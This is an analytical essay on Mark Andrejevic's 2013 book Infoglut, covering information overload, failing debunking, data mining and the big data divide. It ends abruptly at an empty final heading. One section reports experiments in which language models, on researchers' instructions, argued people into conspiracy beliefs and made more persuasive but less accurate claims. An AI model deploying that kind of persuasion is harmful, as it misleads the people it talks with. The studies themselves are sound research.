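# Mark Andrejevic's "Infoglut" (2013): information overload and knowledge without comprehension

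## The big data boom and the book's claim about evidence

*Infoglut: How Too Much Information Is Changing the Way We Think and Know* (2013) is a book by Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar who writes about surveillance and popular culture. Andrejevic uses "infoglut" to describe a condition in which people face far more information, and more rival accounts of the same events, than they can assess. His two main claims are that evidence then loses much of its power to settle public arguments, and that the companies, parties and governments that own large databases gain a way to predict and influence people without understanding them.

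Andrejevic worked professionally for seven years before graduate school, and had published *Reality TV: The Work of Being Watched* and *iSpy* before Routledge published *Infoglut*. According to its acknowledgments, the book is largely a product of a fellowship at the University of Queensland's Centre for Critical and Cultural Studies. The first of its eight chapters is an introduction, and the next five each cover one way of getting past the glut: predictive analytics in policing and security, sentiment analysis (automatically estimating people's feelings, usually from text), prediction markets, the reading of body language, and brain scanning for marketers. The seventh chapter is about conspiracy theory, and the eighth is the conclusion.

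The *Introduction* opens with a *Washington Post* investigation of the US intelligence agencies. By the newspaper's count, the National Security Agency intercepted and stored 1.7 billion emails, phone calls and other communications every day, and sorted a fraction of them into 70 databases. No staff of analysts could read that much. In *Cutting through the Clutter*, a review of the book, the media researcher Daniel Trottier (2013) noted that Andrejevic is interested in how people cope with information overload, rather than in the usual worry that it makes them freeze. They look for ways to "cut through the clutter", a phrase that recurs throughout the book.

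### Data mining and the "end of theory"

Data mining is the automated search for patterns in a large body of data, including patterns nobody thought to look for. This makes it different from an ordinary database query, where the user already knows what to ask. Andrejevic gives an example from American politics in *The Big Data Divide* (2014), an article on the same themes. Republican consultants discovered in the early 1970s that Mercury owners were far more likely to vote Republican than owners of any other make of car. The consultants lacked the money and computers to use this finding, but their successors have both.

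The Mercury finding is a correlation. Learning that someone drives a Mercury raises the probability that they vote Republican, so P(Republican | Mercury) is greater than P(Republican). That is enough for a campaign deciding whose doors to knock on. An explanation of why the two go together would also let the campaign work out what happens when something changes. Presumably a Democrat who inherits a Mercury stays a Democrat, but nobody can infer that from the correlation alone.

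In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that enormous data sets made explanations unnecessary. Scientists learn to distrust correlations, which may be coincidences, so they propose a mechanism and test it. Anderson thought this procedure was now obsolete: "Correlation is enough." He pointed out that Google ranks web pages by the statistics of incoming links, without explaining why one page is better than another. His best example from science was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life forms. Venter knew almost nothing about them except that each had a unique sequence.

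The Venter example is weaker than Anderson made it sound. A strange sequence counts as a new species only to someone who already has a theory of what DNA is and how species differ. Anderson also conceded that any guesses about how the organisms live would come from comparing them with better-known species.

Andrejevic granted that Anderson's piece was a quick magazine manifesto, and made the standard corrections: programmers still need statistical models, and specialists still have to judge what goes into the analysis and what comes out. His own complaint was that "one thing data cannot do is set the agenda." Somebody has to decide which questions to put to a database, and if theories about justice or democracy are out of date too, its owner decides. Andrejevic kept a narrower version of Anderson's thesis, that data mining can produce findings people can act on even though nobody expected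 them or can explain them. He called these post-comprehension knowledge, and much of the book is about the tools that promise to supply it.

The other writer in the background is David Weinberger, whose 2011 book *Too Big to Know* argued that some knowledge now exists only in networks of computers and people, and is too big for any one person to hold. (Andrejevic's last chapter is subtitled "Knowledge Small Enough to Know".) In a magazine column, *Understanding big data vs. theory*, Weinberger (2012) gave the example of aspirin, which people knew cured headaches long before anyone knew how. He agreed that the explanation was worth having, since chemists who know which enzyme aspirin inhibits can look for compounds that inhibit it better. But he thought that knowledge would keep getting further ahead of understanding, and that people should get used to it.

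Weinberger was fairly cheerful about this. According to one reader's summary of the book, also titled *Too big to know*, he argues that people will always disagree, because anyone can find a contradictory claim on the web, and that they can no longer rely on authority. Andrejevic starts from much the same facts. Weinberger had written that the smartest person in the room is now the room itself, and Andrejevic replied that "much depends on who owns and operates the room."

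### How evidence loses its force

In a passage that the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2015) quotes in *the big data divide*, Andrejevic forecasts that two "information cultures" will exist side by side. In one, computers will act on patterns nobody comprehends, while in the other, people will make sense of the world as they always have, through news reports, blog posts, conversation and their own experience. His claim about evidence concerns the second culture.

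A reader who wants to know whether a government is telling the truth about a war can easily find a rebuttal to any report online, and a rebuttal to that rebuttal. Nobody can check them all, so the reader needs a newspaper, university or fact-checker to judge between them. But these institutions now seem to be parties to the dispute themselves. Trottier quotes a passage from the seventh chapter on the apparent failure of "those systems that were supposed to help us adjudicate between rival accounts". The number of fact-checkers is growing, but partisans treat them as one more faction.

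Debunking stops working in the way critics expect. They assume that a government rules partly through an official story, so exposing the story weakens the government. But proving one account false does not establish another, and an audience that has watched critics take apart every account has little reason to trust the next. A politician with something to hide therefore has less need of censorship, because it may be easier to add accounts than to suppress them. Carrigan (2015), in *a dystopian vision of where the infoglut is leading us*, quotes Andrejevic on politicians who use "infoglut" strategies, putting out contradictory reports and setting expert against expert in a struggle that does "little more than fill air time".

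People still have to decide things, so they take shortcuts. Andrejevic lists gut instinct, emotional response and "thin-slicing", which means making a snap decision based on a tiny fraction of the evidence. In the passage in Carrigan's post, he calls these the "poor person's" strategies because the rich own databases instead.

The theory behind this comes from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who wrote of a decline (Andrejevic also says "demise") of symbolic efficiency. Symbolic efficiency is the power of an account or an institution to settle what counts as true, whatever people privately think of the person speaking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Slavoj Žižek* gives his example of priests who recite the mass in Latin to people who don't know the language. The congregation does not need to understand the words, as long as they believe that the priest does. Žižek thinks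 political authority works the same way, through a "big Other", the order of offices and institutions that officials speak for and through which people believe things they could not justify themselves. Symbolic efficiency declines when people disregard the office and see only a person with his own interests.

If no institution credibly knows the truth, conspiracy theory is one way to restore order, by imagining a hidden group that knows and runs everything. "Real-izing the 'Big Other'", the first section of Andrejevic's seventh chapter, *Theory Glut*, begins with an awkward story from his graduate seminar on media theory. His students recommended the film *Zeitgeist*, which he skimmed and found to contain claims of secret cabals manipulating religion and a controlled detonation at the World Trade Center. The students had thought it belonged with the kind of criticism he was teaching them.

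### Iraq, the climate and Glenn Beck

The book's main political example is the Bush administration's handling of the Iraq war. Andrejevic takes his analysis from Žižek, who based it on a joke in Freud. In the joke, a man accused of returning a kettle broken replies that he never borrowed it, that he returned it unbroken, and that it was broken when he got it. In *The Iraq War*, written a week before the invasion, Žižek (2003) found the same pattern in Washington's arguments for war. Washington argued that Saddam Hussein had links to al-Qaeda, that even if he did not, his regime was a menace to its neighbors, and that removing him would help resolve the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Žižek's objection was that there were "TOO MANY reasons".

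The three reasons for war could all have been true together, unlike the man's contradictory excuses in the kettle joke. The affair of the Al Qa'Qaa weapons facility, which appears in the book's *Index*, matches the joke better. In October 2004, days before the presidential election, news broke that more than 300 tons of high explosives had vanished from the site. Officials suggested that the Iraqis had moved them before American troops arrived. One Pentagon official said Russian forces had helped. The Pentagon also produced an army officer whose unit had removed and destroyed some 250 tons of munitions from the facility. Even a voter who believed none of these accounts could come away thinking that the matter was unclear, which was enough for the officials' purposes.

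In Sylvia and Andrejevic's interview *The Future of Critique* (2016), Andrejevic looked back to a different moment, when he watched Colin Powell, the secretary of state, present the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. He thought anyone following the news could have picked the presentation apart, but that it would have made no difference because "they're going to invade no matter what." Powell was performing "an outdated function", he said, though he admitted that he was "pushing it far". The memory illustrates how little debunking could achieve, but it is a poor example of information overload. Powell gave the world one definite story, backed by satellite photographs and intercepted calls, and governments justified wars that way long before anyone had too much information.

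On climate change, Andrejevic describes an "infinite swirling of the facts" in which narratives debunk each other while "power continues its course relatively unharassed." The mechanism is easier to see here than in the Iraq case. A government that wants to invade a country needs support for a specific act. An industry that wants nothing to happen needs only doubt, and any number of incompatible doubts will do: the planet is not warming, or it is but the sun is responsible, or people are responsible but it will be pleasant. (Andrejevic wondered whether disappointment with debates like this one was part of the appeal of new materialism, a school of theory that credits matter with agency.)

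Glenn Beck, a Fox News host, is an example of feeling put ahead of fact. *Glenn Beck and Affective Media Production* (Jutel, 2016) describes him as becoming "a powerful populist demagogue and leader of the Tea Party" after Barack Obama's election. According to Trottier, Andrejevic sees Beck's career as a sign that conspiracy theory was entering the mainstream. Viewers get to feel like critics who see through experts, and gut feeling replaces expert research. The technical term for this is affect, a bodily feeling that acts on people before they reason or put it into words. Trottier finds the resulting skepticism conservative in effect, since people who doubt every expert equally have no grounds for changing anything.

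### Abundance or distrust?

The argument has some problems, which are easiest to see in the case of Iraq. If a glut of competing accounts caused the confusion, people exposed to the same glut should have ended up about equally confused. But in 2003, University of Maryland researchers asked Americans about three false beliefs, including that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Of those who got their news mainly from Fox, 80 percent held at least one, compared with 23 percent of the public broadcasting audience. Some of that gap must come from people choosing outlets they already agreed with, but that would mean their existing views did much to produce the false beliefs.

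There were also fewer competing narratives before the invasion than the argument requires. Susan Moeller's 2004 study of American reporting on weapons of mass destruction found that most journalists accepted the administration's framing and that many stories simply repeated its view. Arsenault and Castells, in *Conquering the Minds, Conquering Iraq*, describe an administration that claimed "unassailable evidence" of Iraqi weapons. More than 18 months after the official end of the war, half the population still believed that Iraq had had such weapons or a developed program to build them, despite compelling evidence to the contrary. This serious failure of evidence looks more like the persistence of an old-fashioned dominant narrative than the confusion of people with too many narratives to choose from.

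The tactic of manufacturing doubt is also older than the web. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, when most American households had a handful of television channels. Trust in government also collapsed before the web. In surveys compiled by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77 percent in 1964 to 36 percent in 1974, during the years of Vietnam and Watergate. Abundant information probably makes doubt easier to spread and find, but the evidence that it creates distrust is weak.

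Žižek's own theory supports the same conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his view of modern ideology as "they know it, but they are doing it anyway", meaning that people can see through their leaders and still obey them. If he is right, debunking was never as powerful as critics hoped, and its failure in 2003 can be explained without information technology.

Most of Andrejevic's cases come from the American right, including Bush, climate denial, Beck and Fox, and he writes of a "postmodern right" that took over the methods of left-wing critique. Perhaps the right did use those methods more, but a general condition should also appear elsewhere, and *Zeitgeist* in the graduate seminar is one of his few examples from outside the right. In the 2003 text, Žižek also criticized the war's opponents, accusing them of "the same inconsistent logic" because they argued both that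 inspectors would deal with Saddam more efficiently and that the whole business was really about oil. Andrejevic himself called the decline "a really broad claim" in the 2016 interview and would not say that it held in every instance.

### Experiments on evidence and belief

The claim also implies that good evidence should do little to change the minds of people who distrust the usual authorities, which psychologists can test. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known test, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Each participant rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had a three-round written conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to argue against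 the theory with people in the treatment group by answering each person's own evidence. The control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Roughly a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2 percent true and none false.

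This is a problem for Andrejevic, because if he is right, evidence should persuade conspiracy believers least. One possible defense is that the participants trusted the machine as a neutral party, which would make it a new kind of shortcut. Esther Boissin and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 955 participants, telling some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by a similar amount either way, so the arguments themselves seem to have persuaded people. A better defense is that the experiment removed the glut of information. Participants spent several minutes with a single patient opponent who could answer every point, without interruption from competing sources, and hardly anyone encounters evidence that way on a news feed.

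A follow-up study fits the book's claim much better. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which argued either for or against the theory. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants rated the version that promoted conspiracies more favorably. So people respond to what looks like evidence, and a fluent system can produce that for either side. The truth still had some advantage. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far worse at spreading conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs it had produced.

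Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar on ordinary political questions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Their experiments tested 19 language models on 707 issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These replies resemble the flood of accounts Andrejevic described, but within a single conversation, and they persuaded people, whereas he expected the flood to leave them numb.

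Andrejevic's complaint when he watched Powell was that correct beliefs have no consequences, which none of these studies measured. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood came closer in an older experiment, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). They showed Americans misleading statements that Donald Trump had made about crime and jobs in the 2016 campaign, and gave some participants a journalist's correction. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but the supporters liked Trump just as much afterward.

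## Prediction without understanding: the book's second claim

A company that wants post-comprehension knowledge, meaning findings it can act on without explaining them, starts by collecting whatever records it can get, because it does not yet know which details will matter. It then picks an outcome it cares about, such as which employees will quit, and uses software to search the records for anything correlated with it. If a pattern keeps predicting the outcome in new cases, the company uses it without needing to ask why it holds.

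Andrejevic's 2014 article *The Big Data Divide* gives the example of Mercury owners, who tended to vote Republican. Its other example is that online job applicants who used a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, went on to perform better and change jobs less often than those who used the browser that came with the computer. Few applicants would guess that an employer might care which browser they used.

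Andrejevic calls such findings inexplicable, but that seems too strong for either example. People who bother to replace their browser may also make more effort at work, and an employer could test that guess but doesn't need to. His claim is more plausible for models that combine a huge number of variables, and he quotes the head of a data-mining company who said that no human could fully follow the connections such machines make. But his own example is hypothetical: a mix of eating habits, weather and location that happens to correlate with poor performance in a particular job. Most of his evidence concerns explanations that nobody looked for, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could find them.

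The book traces the ambition back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in a passage that appears in Carrigan's post *big data, post-democracy and boardroom liberalism*. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. In the digital era, Andrejevic writes, the computer and the database take over this role. The comparison overstates what a database can do, because Laplace's intelligence predicted from an understanding of how nature worked, while a data miner only derives probabilities from records of things that went together in the past.

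### Monitoring first, suspects later

Detectives traditionally start with a suspect and then watch that person, whereas data mining starts with data about everyone and finds suspects in it. Trottier quotes Andrejevic on this "reversal of the relationship between targeting and comprehensive surveillance." To learn what sets fraudsters apart, an investigator needs records of honest people to compare them with. And since any detail might turn out to predict fraud, nobody can say in advance what to leave out.

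The same records can also serve many purposes. In a passage from the book quoted in Carrigan (2015), *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, Andrejevic cites the data-mining consultant Colleen McCue, who wrote that the tools companies use to spot customers about to switch cell phone providers also work against terrorism. Such reuse makes consent nearly meaningless, because shoppers cannot agree to a use that nobody has thought of yet.

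Andrejevic's example is the FBI, which he says tried to find covert Iranian agents by mining grocery purchases in the San Francisco area in 2005 and 2006. The book treats this as fact, and *Book Review for Mark Andrejevic's Infoglut*, by the anthropology student Colin Ford, does too. The claim comes from a November 2007 story by Jeff Stein in *Congressional Quarterly*, which survives as a repost by the Investigative Project on Terrorism, *FBI hoped to follow falafel trail to Iranian terrorists here*. Stein's unnamed sources told him that the bureau hoped a spike in falafel sales, combined with other data, would lead to Iranian agents. They said two senior counterterrorism officials came up with the plan, and the head of the criminal investigations division soon stopped it. He reportedly argued that putting people on a terrorist list for what they ate was ridiculous and possibly illegal.

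An FBI spokesman at first would neither confirm nor deny the story, but later that month the bureau denied it. Its head of public affairs, John Miller (2007), wrote in *FBI Response to Congressional Quarterly Article* that he had asked the two officials and everyone else who would have known about the program, and none of them had heard of it. He called the story "too ridiculous to be true." The FBI had an obvious interest in denying the story, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources, and Andrejevic should have called it an allegation.

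Even if Stein was right, this is an odd case of data mining. The FBI would have started with the theory that Iranian agents buy Middle Eastern food and then looked for people who fitted it, rather than finding an unexpected pattern in the data. Andrejevic calls the example "crude" and uses it only to show how an agency might reuse data that shops collected for their own purposes.

The bigger problem with such a plan is arithmetic. Suppose that a population of 1,000,000 contains 100 real targets, and that a test catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Andrejevic.) The test flags 99 targets. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999 of them. So

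P(target | flagged) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

which is about 1 percent. Roughly 99 out of every 100 people on the list are innocent, and this test is far more accurate than anything based on falafel could be. Targets are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces many more false alarms than hits. For half the people on the list to be real targets, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. The proportions in Stein's story were no better. A CIA veteran told him that a million Iranians lived in California, and Stein wrote that the authorities had arrested fewer than a handful of terrorists or spies among Iranian refugees in 25 years.

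The test is still useful for narrowing a search. A person it flags is about 98 times more likely to be a target than someone picked at random, and investigators can start with 10,098 names instead of a million. In an excerpt in Carrigan (2015), *the micro-sociology of algorithmic authority*, Andrejevic similarly argues that forecasts, which spread probabilities across a population, can help the police decide where to look but never reach the certainty that would justify arresting someone for a crime they have not committed.

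Problems arise when somebody uses the list to make decisions about individuals. An airline that barred everyone on it would bar 9,999 harmless people. Andrejevic writes that to a person who has lost out on a job, a loan or health care this way, the difference between a probability and a certainty is "immaterial" for all practical purposes. Carrigan asks whether the people who act on a score remember that it is only a probability. He can imagine doctors treating it with some care, but he is less sure about workers in insecure jobs that employers have deliberately stripped of skill.

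### Policing, feelings, bets, bodies and brains

Andrejevic thinks predictive policing suited governments that were short of money. A passage in Carrigan's post *big data and the politics of austerity* describes "a kind of actuarial model of crime", in which better information allegedly makes up for missing officers. The police treat crime roughly as an insurer treats accidents, estimating where it is likely and sending resources there without looking for the cause. That may be enough to decide where to patrol tonight, but if city officials knew why burglaries kept happening on one street, they might find a better response than sending a police car.

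*Social networks for sentiment analysis*, a mailing-list message by Andrejevic that a blog republished, describes companies that offered to search online posts for the "dominant feeling tone" around a product or campaign, so that clients would not have to read individual messages. An excerpt in Carrigan (2015), *digital capitalism, fetishistic disavowal and faux-collectives*, describes another start-up's "vibology meter", which supposedly showed how the web feels. Andrejevic objects that the meter gives a scattered crowd a single imaginary voice. He compares this to an election in which many people weakly support the winner and a large minority strongly object. The totals show a clear mandate, though it may not match the view of any particular person or group.

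Trottier quotes Andrejevic's phrase for this, "aggregation without collectivization". The software combines data about people who have never discussed or decided anything together. Opinion polls and elections also do this, but online monitoring is more worrying because someone complaining about a phone online has no idea that a company is counting the complaint, while people who answer a poll know the question and can refuse to answer it. Andrejevic's 2011 article *The work that affective economics does* also describes marketers running controlled experiments on consumers to manipulate their behavior.

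In a prediction market, people bet on future events by trading contracts. If a contract pays $1 when a bill passes and nothing otherwise, a price of 30 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 30 percent. Supporters think such prices beat expert forecasts. Andrejevic complains, in a passage Trottier quotes, that these markets shift attention from "what should happen to what will happen." Traders can profit from predicting whether the bill will pass, but not from judging correctly whether it is just.

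This is a bit unfair to the markets, since people arguing about what should happen often need to know what will. A good forecast of unemployment under two different budgets would improve a debate between them, although somebody would still have to decide how much unemployment matters compared with other things. The complaint applies only if people treat the price as a substitute for the debate, and some enthusiasts do talk as if it were. In *Prediction*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Alex Danco (2025) called prediction "the entire game." The firm had led an investment in the prediction market Kalshi.

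People who don't own a database can read body language instead. The book discusses this in the same chapter as thin-slicing, which Malcolm Gladwell made popular. *Reading the Surface* (Andrejevic, 2010), an earlier article on the subject, discusses the television drama *Lie to Me*, whose hero finds a hidden bomb by questioning a suspect and watching his face. Viewers learned from poker broadcasts to spot "tells", the small gestures that give away a player's hand, and news programs hired experts to do the same with politicians. The experts look at twitches, posture and tone of voice and ignore what the person is saying, which in political coverage means ignoring the policies. After the 2008 vice-presidential debate, one of them faulted Sarah Palin for smiling while Joe Biden talked about life after the death of his wife and one of their children. Another had concluded from watching Palin's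 convention speech that she was a loving mother.

The method also defeats itself, because once people know how gestures are read, they can lie with them as easily as with words. Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent who appeared on television as one of these experts, taught poker players that steepled hands signal confidence, and then advised them to use such signals when bluffing.

Brain scans seem to avoid this problem, because people cannot control the blood flow in their brains as easily as their hands. Neuromarketers scan volunteers' brains to measure their response to advertising, and infer what the volunteers want from which regions become active. Andrejevic cites a press report claiming that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex meant that a consumer was "itching to buy". In 2008, an Indian court convicted a murder suspect based on electrical readings that supposedly showed memories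 of the crime. According to Andrejevic's article *Brain Whisperers*, neuromarketers say that bodies are more truthful than words for marketing purposes. In the interview with Sylvia, Andrejevic replied that this "has to be demonstrated, rather than taken at face value."

Brain scanning does not fit well with the Mercury example. A neuromarketer who sees desire in a scan has a theory of what that part of the brain does and claims to have found out why someone buys, which a data miner does not. Andrejevic had noticed the difference by 2010, when he wrote that data mining gives up looking for hidden depths altogether. All five tools let their users avoid listening to people's reasons, but only some of them produce knowledge without comprehension.

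### The big data divide

The big data divide is the gap between those who can collect and mine data about a population and those whose data they mine. The researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford had already distinguished the "Big Data rich" from the "Big Data poor", meaning those with and without access to data for research. Andrejevic extended the idea to everyone whom database owners sort into categories, such as good and bad credit risks.

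Part of the gap is physical, because mining data on this scale takes server farms that use as much energy as a small city, according to an excerpt Carrigan quotes. The rest is a difference in what people can know. Andrejevic explains this difference using a proposal from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, who wanted people to have access to their own data so that their computers could help run their lives. Andrejevic does not object to this, but he thinks it would leave most of the gap in place. A news site recommends articles by comparing each reader with others who have similar tastes, and no reader could find that pattern in their own records, however complete. Giving everyone a copy of the whole database would not help much either, since hardly anyone has the machines to process it.

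Andrejevic argued in 2016 that cheaper computers will not solve this, because by the time everyone has today's processing power, the owners of the infrastructure will have even more. How much this lead matters depends on how the data is used. A political party needs better data than its opponent, so a permanent lead helps it a lot. A hospital trying to predict which patients will fall ill only needs enough data to do so, and loses nothing if an advertising company has more.

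In the book's worst case for politics, the divide combines with the collapse of evidence. A party fills the news with contradictory reports and feuding experts, much as the Bush administration did over the missing explosives in Iraq. Meanwhile, it searches its database for messages that trigger anxiety or impulse "with defined probabilities of success", in the passage Carrigan quotes. Fact-checkers keep refuting the reports even though the reports no longer decide votes.

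This argument has a gap, because predicting people's behavior is different from influencing it. A campaign can use the Mercury finding to decide whom to visit, but not to learn what would change anyone's mind. To learn that, it has to send a message to a random half of its list and compare how the two halves behave. This experiment identifies a cause even if nobody on the staff knows why the message works. So the worst case depends more on experiments than on correlations, and on whether those experiments identify messages with large effects.

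Andrejevic does not show that they do. He presented the scenario as a dystopia, and in the 2016 interview he said that the practical usefulness of this kind of knowledge was "often more assumed than it is demonstrated". The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against the scenario. Tailoring messages to each person mattered less than how the researchers trained and prompted the models, and the most persuasive messages were full of factual claims, which the party in Andrejevic's scenario does not need.

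### When is a correlation enough?

A reliable correlation is enough for someone who only wants a forecast and can tolerate mistakes. A campaign worker who visits a Mercury owner expecting a Republican and meets a Democrat loses five minutes, and a shop that sends coupons to 9,999 people who don't want them loses some postage. The same number of mistakes would be disastrous for a police force making arrests.

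The browser pattern is also useful only as long as applicants don't know about it. Once they did, they would install Firefox before applying, and the employer could no longer use browser choice to distinguish between them. Steepled hands lose their value in poker the same way once players have taken Navarro's course. An employer who knew that the pattern was really about taking trouble over things could look for that quality in some other way, but one who doesn't understand the pattern has to keep it secret. Andrejevic blames the opacity of these decisions mostly on the complexity of the models, but secrecy would prevent applicants from challenging even a simple correlation.

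Andrejevic's strongest argument is about who chooses the question. He grants that prediction is desirable when, for example, it triggers medical treatment just in time to prevent serious complications. He then imagines a private insurer that mines its clients' data to cancel their coverage just before the big bills arrive. The same accurate forecast could serve both purposes, and the data can't determine whether to treat patients or drop them. This is what he means by saying that data cannot set the agenda, and why he thought Anderson's "end of theory" would leave the decision to whoever owns the database.

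The software may search for predictors automatically and find surprising ones, but somebody first has to choose the outcome it will predict, and the owner's interests also influence that choice. A textbook that Andrejevic quotes defines meaningful patterns as those that lead to "some advantage, usually an economic advantage". In the browser example, staying in the job counted as success, which is an employer's idea of success. A worker who left for better pay would not share it.

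An insurer that knew exactly how a disease develops could cancel a customer's policy even more efficiently than one that had only a correlation, so this part of Andrejevic's complaint is about power. It would still hold if every correlation came with an explanation.

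## Reviews and Andrejevic's later defence, 2013 to 2016

Routledge released *Infoglut* in June 2013, the month newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. The first revelations included PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained emails, chats and files from companies such as Google and Facebook. The book came out too soon to cover PRISM, and Trottier, reviewing it for the journal *tripleC*, remarked that Andrejevic "does not address this topic directly". He still found the book helpful for understanding such programs, because they collect data first and look for correlations later. *The Big Data Divide*, published in 2014, did mention governments that "piggyback on these databases", meaning databases owned by companies.

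The reviewer for *Choice*, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy, also thought the NSA controversy made the book more relevant. The review, which Routledge reprints, recommended the book but warned that readers would need to know some cultural theory. A library blog post, Philadelphia Book Review's *Infoglut by Mark Andrejevic* (2014), called it "dark, but carefully argued" and noted that the Oxford English Dictionary traces the word "infoglut" back to at least 1984. In August 2014 the Association of Internet Researchers gave the book its annual book award. In *Announcing Winner of Nancy Baym Annual Book Award*, the association's president, Lori Kendall (2014), quoted the three judges, who chose the book unanimously and expected it to "help set the theoretical agenda" for critical research on big data.

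The most substantial criticism came from two reviewers who liked the book. Alex McVey, in *Surveillance & Society* (2014), thought anyone engaged in left-wing politics in a digital age should read it. Ford, on the blog *The Geek Anthropologist* in 2015, called it a "landmark effort", though he found its movement between philosophers "bewildering" at times. Andrejevic's best answers to them are in his article *The Big Data Divide* and his 2016 interview with J. J. Sylvia, but he intended neither as a reply. He submitted the article two months before the book came out, and he does not mention the reviews in the interview.

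### How new is this kind of surveillance?

McVey's main complaint was that Andrejevic exaggerates the break with older surveillance. Andrejevic does warn that the decline of symbolic efficiency is incomplete, and that real prediction falls far short of *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. But McVey still saw "totalizing tendencies" in passages like the one forecasting a push for data on "entire populations" rather than on suspicious groups. McVey argued that surveillance still falls disproportionately on people because of their race, gender or disability, and that designers can build the same biases into new software.

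The book's example of the FBI and the falafel supports McVey, because it illustrates how an agency can collect data about everyone and still treat some groups much worse than others. If the story is true, the grocery records covered shoppers of every background, but suspicion would have fallen on people who bought Middle Eastern food.

Andrejevic grants in *The Big Data Divide* that sorting people with big data has a good deal in common with older practices. Oscar Gandy had described in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) how businesses used personal data to make decisions about workers and customers. David Lyon, building on Gandy, called this "social sorting", the use of surveillance to assess people's risks and assign them worth. Andrejevic adds older cases, such as redlining, in which American banks and insurers refused to serve whole neighborhoods. He also cites Lyon's 1994 view that computers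 only made existing practices more efficient, more widespread and harder to see.

Andrejevic disagrees with Lyon about "emergent" patterns, which nobody could have anticipated or guessed. A bank that redlined a neighborhood had decided beforehand that addresses mattered, and someone it turned down could at least suspect the reason. An applicant who loses out on a job because of their web browser has no reason to suspect it. Andrejevic thinks this makes data mining different in kind from earlier sorting, and he is probably right about patterns as odd as that one.

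But this does not answer McVey's point about race and gender, because an unexpected pattern can reproduce an old prejudice. Suppose that hiring software has no data on applicants' race, but rejects anyone with a certain mix of shopping habits because past employees with those habits got poor ratings. If, to invent some numbers, 60 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants have the habits, the software rejects Black applicants three times as often. The ratings may have come from prejudiced managers. An employer who looked for an explanation might discover this, but one who was satisfied with the correlation would have to compare rejection rates by race, and might never think to do so. Andrejevic's claim about unforeseeable patterns therefore makes McVey's worry more serious.

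He came closer to the subject in the interview with Sylvia. People he interviewed often told him that surveillance was dangerous only under a bad government. Andrejevic answered that he had "yet to see a purely nonbad regime", and that the people who said this were mostly not those their society discriminated against. He mentioned laws that American states were then passing to permit some kinds of discrimination. Still, he said others had done useful work on the topic, and he was interested in forms of sorting "beyond the current collective imagination". This division of labor is reasonable, but readers who rely on the book alone will learn little about which groups suffer most.

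### Affect theory and thing-power

Andrejevic draws on theories of affect, the bodily feeling that comes before reasoning. Trottier quotes a passage, based on the theorist Brian Massumi, in which power works by managing the "ambient feeling tone" that makes false claims feel true. But Andrejevic also accuses affect theory of sharing neuromarketing's premise that the body's reactions matter more than what people say and argue.

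McVey thought this was one of the book's more interesting claims, but "rushed". A shared interest in what happens before conscious thought does not show that the theorists are helping the marketers. The theory might just as well help people resist them, as when Andrejevic uses Massumi to criticize political manipulation. McVey also noted that Andrejevic ends with a subtler position, in which affect is neither opposed to reason nor identical to it.

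Ford objected to a similar comparison involving the political theorist Jane Bennett. Bennett writes of "thing-power", the capacity of things to have effects of their own, and wants people to stop seeing themselves as the only agents in the world. Andrejevic found a "disturbing affinity" between her view and the argument that it is arrogant to think humans could change the climate. Ford replied that people who deny climate change often leave the weather to God, which Bennett never does. Bennett also tells readers to take responsibility for their surroundings, and hopes that closer attention to things will make production and consumption more sustainable.

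Ford is right, and the comparison also has a logical problem. The denier's argument requires that humans have little effect on the atmosphere, but Bennett's claim that things have effects too is compatible with humans having enormous ones. Carbon dioxide traps heat whatever anyone believes about it, which makes it a pretty good example of thing-power and is also why human emissions matter.

By 2016 Andrejevic was putting the point more carefully. He told Sylvia that the turn to affect in theory "parallels" one in marketing and data collection, and that he was trying to find out what the theories offered beyond the parallel. He quoted the media theorist Alexander Galloway, who asked why some philosophers' pictures of reality coincide with "the software of big business". Andrejevic suspected that some humanities scholars wanted a share of the prestige of science and technology. He would have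 preferred neuroscientists to learn from the humanities, which have studied emotion for much longer.

All this may explain why the theories became popular, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a theory that spread because it suited the technology industry could still be true. He makes a better argument when he demands that neuromarketers prove that bodies are more truthful than words. Researchers could test that claim, and the objection applies only to affect theorists who share the marketers' confidence in it.

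### The remedy

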